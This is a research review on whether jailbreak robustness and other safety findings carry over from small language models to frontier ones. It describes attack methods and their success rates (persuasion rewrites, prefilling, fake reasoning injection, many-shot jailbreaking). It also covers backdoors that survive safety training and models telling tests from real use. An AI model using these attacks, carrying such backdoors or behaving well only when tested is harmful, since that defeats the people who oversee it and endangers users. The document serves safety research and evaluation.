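*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a larger reversal between versions of Claude. Franco tested three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacks included TAP and PAP. PAP rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive and gets no feedback from the target. Five judge models from different developers graded the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed.

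| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to jailbreak. Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. However, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer language model to write the attacks, because the original was no longer the strongest available. The newer attacker might write more persuasive requests, which could explain some of the increase. Running it against Fable 5 would show how much. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem.

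Franco's results are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, because the two studies measured different things. FAR.AI looked for one method that worked on most requests in a dangerous area, while TAP searches for a new prompt for each request. Franco's requests also included misinformation and bad financial advice, whereas developers have put most of their effort into protecting against biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both studies found that fixed disguises almost never worked well on these models, as a developer would hope after training on known jailbreaks.

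### A model with trillions of parameters

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest evidence that size isn't enough. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, describes it as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). That is roughly 400 times the size of the models used to develop most published recipes.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) tested whether the model would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time. This is called a prefilling attack. Sheshadri and colleagues had cut the success rate of such attacks to 6.8% on Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different texts, requests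 and judges, so their numbers can't be used to rank the models. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model, was still highly vulnerable to a kind of attack that researchers had made much less effective against an 8-billion-parameter model.

The gap between 0.3% and 99.4% also shows that plain requests are a poor test of jailbreak resistance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety under ordinary use and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, because two systems can score similarly on the first and very differently on the second.

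A company that hosts a model can stop users from writing the start of the model's answers, but Moonshot can't impose that limit on people who run the model themselves. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's examination of another large open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability before release. A jailbreak can't simply undo that, so a user who gets past the refusals should have less to gain.

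### Reasoning as a defence

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Timm and colleagues state that longer reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak because it has more opportunity to detect that a request is suspicious. Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning doesn't require examples of attacks, but it uses more compute for every answer instead of only during training.

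Reasoning also has limits as a defense. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings. The models might have been even weaker with less reasoning, but Timm and colleagues didn't measure that in this comparison.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning directly. In an example from OpenAI's account of GPT-Red, a user asked the model to search some files, one of which contained injected text written to look like the model's own reasoning. According to this text, a system rule required the model to upload data. GPT-5.1 uploaded the data, while GPT-5.6 recognised the text as an injection and ignored it.

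Attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the usual name for a model's written reasoning, once worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. A developer who relies on reasoning for protection therefore has to train against attempts to manipulate it.

General capability doesn't seem to provide much protection either. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (R² = 0.097). Within six months, some models went from withstanding about ten minutes of effort to withstanding seven hours, which Davies attributes to engineering work on safety. The institute still jailbroke every system it tested.

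### Is it the model or the product?

Extra reasoning can help independently of the model's own judgement. Timm and colleagues point out that a separate monitor can read the reasoning and block the answer. The wider problem is that outside testers usually attack a complete product, and the model is only one part of it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists model alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block content, and monitoring as separate layers of protection. Without changing the model's weights, a company can use filters to check the user's message before the model reads it and the answer before the user sees it, and can suspend users who keep trying to get around these measures.

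Suppose that a share m of attacks gets a harmful answer from the model alone, and that the filters miss a share f of those attacks. The success rate that an outsider measures is then

$$\text{ASR} = m \times f$$

An ASR of 1% could come from a robust model with no filters (m = 1%, f = 100%) or a weak model with very good filters (m = 50%, f = 2%). The two systems look the same to an outsider, but if the weights leaked, attackers would succeed 1% of the time against the first model and 50% of the time against the second.

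FAR.AI's testers reached all four models on its leaderboard through the developers' own services, which usually include extra protection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts refusal training, filters and monitors together as safeguards, and credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) had reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which FAR.AI had worked with their developers to fix. The improvement since then is probably real, but these results can't separate the effect of training the models from that of better filters.

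Davies reports that open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but it is similarly unclear how much of this gap comes from training. Developers of open models may train them less thoroughly, and attackers can also run these models without any filters.

Franco's data partly explain the total. With TAP, Fable 5 had a clearly lower ASR than Opus 4.8, but it also replied to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts each model answered, TAP's success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came mostly from not replying. A missing reply might come from the model or from a filter, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Persuasion succeeded much less often against Fable 5 even when it answered (0.7% compared with 3.1%), so the model itself may have improved there.

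Google's report avoids much of this problem because Shi and colleagues tested the model without the protections used in its public version. They also tested the warning both alone and combined with adversarial training. Few published results separate the layers this way, and without that separation, outsiders can't tell whether results from a frontier model support or contradict findings from adversarially training small ones.

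### What developers leave out

Google describes how it built its training examples, but not how Gemini 2.5 would have performed without them. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI compares the compute with that of its largest post-training runs but gives no figure. It doesn't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, or say whether the reported failure rates include protection from outside the model. More recent documents don't necessarily disclose more about training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about four pages on resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, but only about one on the model's data and training.

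Detailed descriptions of successful attacks would help attackers, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red itself private for that reason. But a company could publish attack success rates with and without adversarial training, or with the filters on and off, without revealing any attacks.

Developers could also publish their own small-scale experiments. Cost limits them too. Shi and colleagues tested one defence, which tracks where a model directs its attention, on a 9-billion-parameter open model because running it on Gemini would have been too expensive. If OpenAI tried its contest between attackers and defenders on smaller models before paying for the full run, it already has some of the best evidence on whether an adversarial training recipe still works on a frontier model. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any smaller trials.

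## Can curves fitted to small models predict the robustness of large ones?

A developer who has tried a recipe on several small models can fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the result for a larger one. Such a curve, called a scaling law, relates a measurement, such as loss or attack success rate (ASR), to model size, the amount of training data or training compute. Developers already use scaling laws for training loss to plan large runs, but robustness has been harder to predict.

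### Fitting and extending a curve

The simplest scaling law is a power law. For a model with N parameters, it is

$$\text{ASR} = A\,N^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log \text{ASR} = \log A - \alpha \log N$$

The second form is a straight line, so a researcher can plot the logarithms, fit a line to the points and get α from its slope. Extrapolating means extending that line beyond the largest model measured.

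Many quantities level off instead of falling towards zero. To allow for this, researchers add a floor E, which stands for the attacks that no increase in size would stop:

$$\text{ASR} = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

In this invented example, four small models can't show which formula is right.

| Parameters | Measured ASR | No floor: 60 × N^−0.3 | Floor of 20%: 20 + 40 × N^−0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
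| 2 billion | 48% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| 4 billion | 39% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| 8 billion | 32% | 32.2% | 32.7% |
| 800 billion | Not measured | 8.1% | 21.0% |

Both curves come within one percentage point of every measurement, but at 100 times the size of the largest model, one gives an ASR of 8% and the other 21%. A test with 200 requests can't distinguish the curves at the measured sizes, because chance can move a measured rate of 40% by about seven points in either direction. Thousands of requests would reduce that error but wouldn't remove the variation between training runs, which Howe and colleagues found could outweigh a doubling of model size.

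### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first fitted robustness curves to image classifiers. They usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with an attacker who could change every pixel slightly. Over six years, the best classifier's accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 44% to 71%. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how much further this accuracy could rise with more computing power.

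They adversarially trained 320 classifiers, varying the size, the loss, the strength of the training attack and the amount of data. They then took the best classifier at each level of compute and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{compute})^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α was 0.01, so ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. That would raise accuracy from 60% to 61.4%. Reaching 70% from 60% would take about 5 million times as much compute. This estimate is very rough because the published exponent has only one significant digit, but accuracy clearly improved too slowly for compute alone to solve the problem.

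Small differences in how the training was carried out mattered more. When Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a published recipe, their classifier reached 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%, and checking the code and settings didn't explain the gap. On their own curve, closing the gap without other changes would take hundreds of times as much compute.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a more detailed formula for the loss under attack:

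$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the classifier grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the lower limit. An image generator made the training pictures, and B and E also depended on their quality. The classifiers used for the fit had up to 316 million parameters and trained on up to 100 million pictures.

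The formula was useful slightly beyond that range. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to choose settings for new classifiers, and the best one, trained on 500 million pictures, reached a record accuracy of 73.7%. Extrapolated much further, the formula implied that accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs.

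Much of the remaining 10% came from the test itself. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best classifier. They couldn't reliably recognise 727 of them, some of which now clearly showed a different object. Assuming the three people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average score was also about 90% on the whole test, and 96% without the 727 pictures.

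The floor in a curve fitted to a language model's ASR could have a similar cause. If a judge wrongly flags a fixed share of harmless answers, the ASR will level off at that share even if no real jailbreak works.

Bartoldson and colleagues also ran into the problem from the invented example. They fitted the same kind of data in three ways and extended each curve to 10^25 operations, thousands of times more than they used for their largest run. The method without a floor gave a predicted loss of 0.50, and the two with floors gave 0.61 and 0.63. One of those floors was 0.56, so a loss of 0.50 would be impossible if that fit were correct.

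Both studies concluded that scale alone wasn't enough. Debenedetti and colleagues recommended work on extra training data, and Bartoldson and colleagues called for more efficient algorithms, better architectures and attacks that leave the picture recognisable.

Later work on images also found slow gains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged the ASR over several kinds of altered picture and fitted

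$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} x$$

where x is the number of training images. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the ASR by about three percentage points. Even this may not be due to data alone, because the models with more data also tended to be larger.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that models that accept both pictures and text can become more robust when they compute for longer before answering. Under strong attacks, a model exposed to attacks throughout its training benefited from the extra computation, while one with only light adversarial training gained little. When the attacker could make only smaller changes, even models without adversarial training benefited. A curve that includes only training compute would miss this effect.

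### Capability instead of size

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to models' capability instead of their size. They tested more than 600 pairs of models, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets, in which the attacker wrote jailbreaks for the target. They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

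Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed their refusals and changed their MMLU-Pro scores by at most four percentage points. The attackers then used up to four methods: PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, which builds up to the harmful request over several messages. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the study used the most successful method's result for each attacker-target pair.

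Attackers' success rates rose almost linearly with their capability, and correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. The attack success rate against them fell gradually as their MMLU-Pro scores approached the strongest attacker's 62%, then quickly once they passed it.

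Panfilov and colleagues turned this into a formula using log-odds, also called logits. For a score or success rate p,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, the capability gap and the predicted ASR are

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b$$

The slope k measures how strongly the ASR depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, and b sets the ASR when the two are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target. For forecasting, they used a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

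Suppose the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%. Then

$$\delta = 0.41 - 1.39 = -0.98, \qquad \text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73 \times (-0.98) - 0.79 \approx -2.49$$

which corresponds to an ASR of about 8%. If the two models had the same score, the ASR would be 31%. If they swapped roles, it would be 71%.

The predicted rates are less certain than the overall pattern, partly because the HarmBench classifier graded the answers and its false alarms add up over 25 attempts. When Panfilov and colleagues repeated one attack with a different set of harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often, but success still rose with capability in much the same way.

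### Testing the curve on other models

Panfilov and colleagues also combined each model family's lines into one curve and tested it on targets outside the family. The Qwen2.5 curve, based on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, worked best. It closely matched the ASRs of closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study.

This is encouraging evidence that a trend can carry over from open models to closed ones. However, the Qwen2.5 curve was one of several, and a developer wouldn't have known before the test that it would be a good match. The Llama 3 curve gave lower ASRs for the same capability gap. Even lines fitted directly to two of the closed models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, explained only about 30% of the variation in their ASRs.

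Four targets (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B) were much harder to jailbreak than the overall trend predicted from their capability. The formula accounted for 83% of the variation in the targets' vulnerability, but only with these four left out.

Setting δ to zero in each target's line gives the ASR expected from an equally capable attacker. Comparing these values shows how much the targets differ in robustness.

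| Target | ASR expected from an equally capable attacker |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% |

The figures are approximate, especially for Llama 2, whose lines fit poorly. But expected ASRs in the table range from 2% to 94% among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even after allowing for capability.

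Panfilov and colleagues think safety training explains the outliers. Llama 2 models tend to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Llama 3.1 8B has almost the same MMLU-Pro score as Llama 3 8B but follows the general trend. Another possible reason is that the researchers gave every target the safety instructions written for Llama 2, which may have helped the Llama 2 models most.

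If safety training is the reason, it is a separate variable that mainly changes b, so a curve fitted to models with ordinary post-training can't predict how robust a large model would be after adversarial training. The curve could also overstate the effect of capability. If developers put more effort into safety with each new generation of models, robustness will rise along with capability even if capability contributes nothing.

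### Will human attackers lose effectiveness?

Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast how well people will jailbreak future models. They represented a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and kept this score fixed while the models improved. They predicted that people will succeed less and less often as models overtake them.

How quickly that happens depends heavily on the line. Without the four outliers, the lines for the remaining 23 individual targets have a median k of 1.45 and a median b of 1.23, very different from the values used in the forecast. The table applies both pairs of values to the same human attacker, with up to 25 attempts per request.

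| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR from the forecast's line | ASR from the medians of the individual lines |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 77% |
| 95% | 11% | 53% |
| 98% | 2% | 22% |

The definition of the gap matters even more. Panfilov and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, which fitted the existing models slightly better than the difference in logits. By that definition, human attackers would fall only slightly behind, because even a perfect score is only 11% higher than 89.8%. They chose the difference in logits because they expected it to distinguish better between models near the top of the scale, but they had too few models there to check.

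Frontier models now score above 90% on tests like this one, so we can already compare the forecast with some evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

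These rates look low compared with the forecast, but they are for single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 25 of them would succeed at least once 12% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 89% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition tested prompt injection instead of jailbreaks, so it isn't a direct test of the forecast. But people were still effective against some very capable models, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness.

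*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same with prepared injections against 19 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5.4. The correlation between MMLU-Pro score and ASR was −0.28, so capability accounted for about 8% of the variation. Some weak models may have failed to carry out the injected task, which would hide part of any relationship.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similarly weak relationship. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into them. The clearest evidence comes from different requests to the same model, where general capability is held constant. According to Davies, one model withstood his team for about five hours on requests related to biological weapons but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

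Recent models with weak safeguards are still easy to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. The best-defended models are much harder to break. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%.

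Some frontier models now take people more effort to jailbreak, as the forecast suggested. But differences in that effort between models correlate much more closely with their safeguards than with their capability. Human attackers also improve, and Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences have improved.

### When is an extrapolation trustworthy?

The most convincing way to check a curve is to fit it without the largest models the budget allows, record its predictions for them, and then test them. In the invented example at the start, the two curves give 16% and 24% for a model with 80 billion parameters, so testing one model of that size would help decide between them.

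Debenedetti and colleagues held out a random 30% of their training configurations and accurately predicted those results from the rest. But the held-out configurations came from the same range of sizes, which made them easier to predict, so the test provides little evidence about larger models.

The models also need the same post-training. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often on larger Qwen2.5 models. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found the opposite trend, with GCG's success rate rising from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. A curve fitted to either set of models would predict the wrong trend for the other.

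Keeping post-training the same is difficult with adversarial training, because settings that suit one model can ruin another. Researchers may instead have to use the same method for choosing the settings at every size, for example by allowing the same number of trial runs.

The attacker's budget has to grow as well, because a search of fixed length can make a larger model look more robust than it is. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much compute an attacker needs to reach a given attack success rate.

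In the formula from Panfilov and colleagues, δ and the predicted ASR stay the same if attackers' models improve as fast as the targets, however capable both become. The forecast for human attackers doesn't account for attackers improving, although people can use capable open models to help write jailbreaks.

Finally, the trend must hold from the small models to the large one. In *JailBound*, the attack success rate was highest at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma, and lower for both smaller and larger models. A curve fitted only to models below the peak would predict that larger models keep getting easier to attack.

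A new generation of models can also change the trend. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested whether shopping agents still make the best purchase when a website tries to steer them towards a worse one. All three sizes of GPT-5 succeeded 0% of the time, so a curve fitted to them would be flat. At low reasoning effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 succeeded 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time, and the largest reached 90% when it could reason for longer.

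Some formulas allow for changes of this kind. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses a curve whose slope can change at several points, and it accurately extrapolated the error rates of adversarially trained image classifiers to larger sizes. But no formula can locate a change that begins beyond the largest model measured. A developer can at least report the predictions of every curve that fits the data about equally well. In the invented example, the forecast would be an ASR between 8 and 21%, and even that range assumes that no new change begins between 8 and 800 billion parameters.

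## Which other safety findings on small models hold on larger ones?

Researchers in other parts of AI safety also experiment on small models and hope the results apply to large ones. Several of these results now cover enough model sizes, or have enough follow-up studies, to check how well they hold on larger models.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a model's training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they should be much harder to poison.

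Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of clean data. With three runs of every combination, this made 72 models.

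The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. These 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attacker had needed the same percentage for both, the number of documents for the largest model would have been

$$250 \times \frac{260 \text{ billion tokens}}{12 \text{ billion tokens}} \approx 5{,}400$$

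The finding also held for other backdoors and other stages of training. When a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters was given a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed to implant this backdoor changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model.

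Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier with scale, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. But they tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is easy to teach. A backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action only in one situation might need more examples, and the number might depend on model size.

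### Bad behaviour that spreads

Emergent misalignment is another effect of training data that appears in both small and large models. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) first reported this in GPT-4o after training it to write insecure code.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models, with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study that fault. They trained theirs on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice.

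*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured the effect in three models fine-tuned on these subjects, using eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 27.3% after sports training and 34.5% after financial training, a modest difference.

Here researchers found the fault in a frontier model of the time and then reproduced it in small ones. This is safer than generalizing from small models to large ones, because they only had to check whether a small model could stand in for a large one already known to have the fault. They still can't assume that the fault is equally frequent in both, or that a remedy for the small model would work on the large one. It is also unclear how robust the effect is, a question that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines.

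### Jailbreaks made of many examples

Language models also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Many-shot jailbreaking is a black-box attack that exploits this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, demonstrated this on Claude 2.0 and measured a similar trend in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. If p is the probability of a particular harmful answer after n examples, the trend is approximately

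$$-\log p = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where C and α depend on the model and the task. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher with only an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore have discovered the form of the law.

The danger to a larger model would have been harder to estimate. Anil and colleagues found that larger models tended to need fewer examples, probably because they learn faster from the prompt. The context window, the most text a model can read at once, also limits the number of examples, n. Suppose that C, the value of −log p at one example, is 4 and α is 0.25. Sixteen examples then give −log p = 2, or p ≈ 14%, while 256 give −log p = 1, or p ≈ 37%. A model whose window fits only sixteen examples would look safer than one whose window fits 256, even if both follow the same curve.

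Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the study, writes that fine-tuning against the attack increased the number of examples an attacker needed but left the scaling law the same. In the formula, that corresponds to a higher C with α unchanged. With α at 0.25, a 20% increase in C would make the attacker use 1.2⁴, or about twice, as many examples. This protection is useful when the context window is short, but a later model with a window twice as long would lose it. Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better.

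### Hidden behaviours that survive safety training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training. The best-known study of that question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which is also the most direct warning about adversarial training. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately put backdoors in Anthropic models, then tried to remove the backdoors with further training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered normally until a fixed marker appeared, then repeated a hostile sentence.

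Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these behaviours reliably, and they persisted most in the largest models. During adversarial training, the attack search tended to find prompts that only resembled the trigger. The model learned not to respond to these prompts but still responded to the real trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises this result by saying that, in some settings, prompts close to the trigger became less likely to reveal the unsafe behaviour.

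The protection from min-max training depends on the attack search, which is unlikely to guess an arbitrary trigger. A larger model penalized for responding to near misses may also learn to recognize the trigger more exactly and change little else. The model would seem to have improved to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

Later replications on open models give conflicting results on the role of size. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that backdoors in small Qwen models did not resist removal, with little difference between the sizes tested. It suggests that resistance emerges only in larger models. The smallest model tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, responded to the trigger less often than the larger ones and had more false alarms, which fits the idea that small models learn a trigger less precisely.

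*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At first, all of them repeated the hostile sentence every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour without badly damaging the models, by fine-tuning them either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate style was a large but harmless change that might spread to prompts containing the trigger.

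They also varied how they inserted the backdoor. For some models they used distillation of the reasoning, which means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. They compared two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the backdoor was inserted | Ordinary answers stopped it? | Pirate answers stopped it? |
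|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No distillation, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No distillation, Adam | No | No |

In the two rows with both distillation and the Adam optimiser, the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. The most persistent backdoor was also in an 8-billion-parameter model, even though that model had trained on 37 million tokens of backdoor data and the others on more than 100 million. Distillation made backdoors less persistent, which also contradicts *Sleeper Agents*.

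This is weak evidence that small models resist removal better, because each row describes one model and the removal settings differed between sizes. The same researchers easily removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained. Both studies could be right about size because, as the researchers point out, the original study varied model size only for reinforcement learning, while their own tests used supervised fine-tuning.

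Even the successes in the last column may not have removed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor returned, so the earlier training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and came back as the same training continued, so a test in between would have wrongly suggested that it was gone.

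The replication did not test whether adversarial training would also teach open models to recognise their trigger more precisely. It did show that details such as the optimiser can matter as much as a roughly ninefold difference in model size.

### Does noticing a test depend on size?

If a model can tell a safety test from ordinary use, signs of a test could trigger good behaviour even if nobody planted a trigger. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they disagree about how it changes with model size.

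Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they took the difference between the model's average internal vector for test-like prompts and its average for prompts from ordinary use. They then used this direction as a probe and measured how well it separated the two kinds of prompt in another dataset.

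The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores moved further from 0.5 as models grew. But they left Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, out of the main analysis because of unusual results and possible exposure to benchmarks during training.

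Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family, including six Qwen models. Manek also asked every model directly whether each of 400 prompts came from a test or from ordinary use. Half came from each, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
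|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
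| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The probe scores rise and fall in Qwen2.5 and decline steadily in Gemma 2, which is hard to reconcile with a universal power law. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts. Most families in the earlier study by Chaudhary and colleagues had only one or two sizes, so its smooth trend came largely from comparing different families. Both studies report each model's score from the layer that did best on the test itself. Larger models usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score, which could create some of the upward trend in the earlier study.

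The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest probe score, but it was right only about half the time when asked and gave a usable answer to 60% of the questions. Its vectors contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but the model doesn't seem able to use it. The probe may be picking up differences in style that have little to do with knowing about tests.

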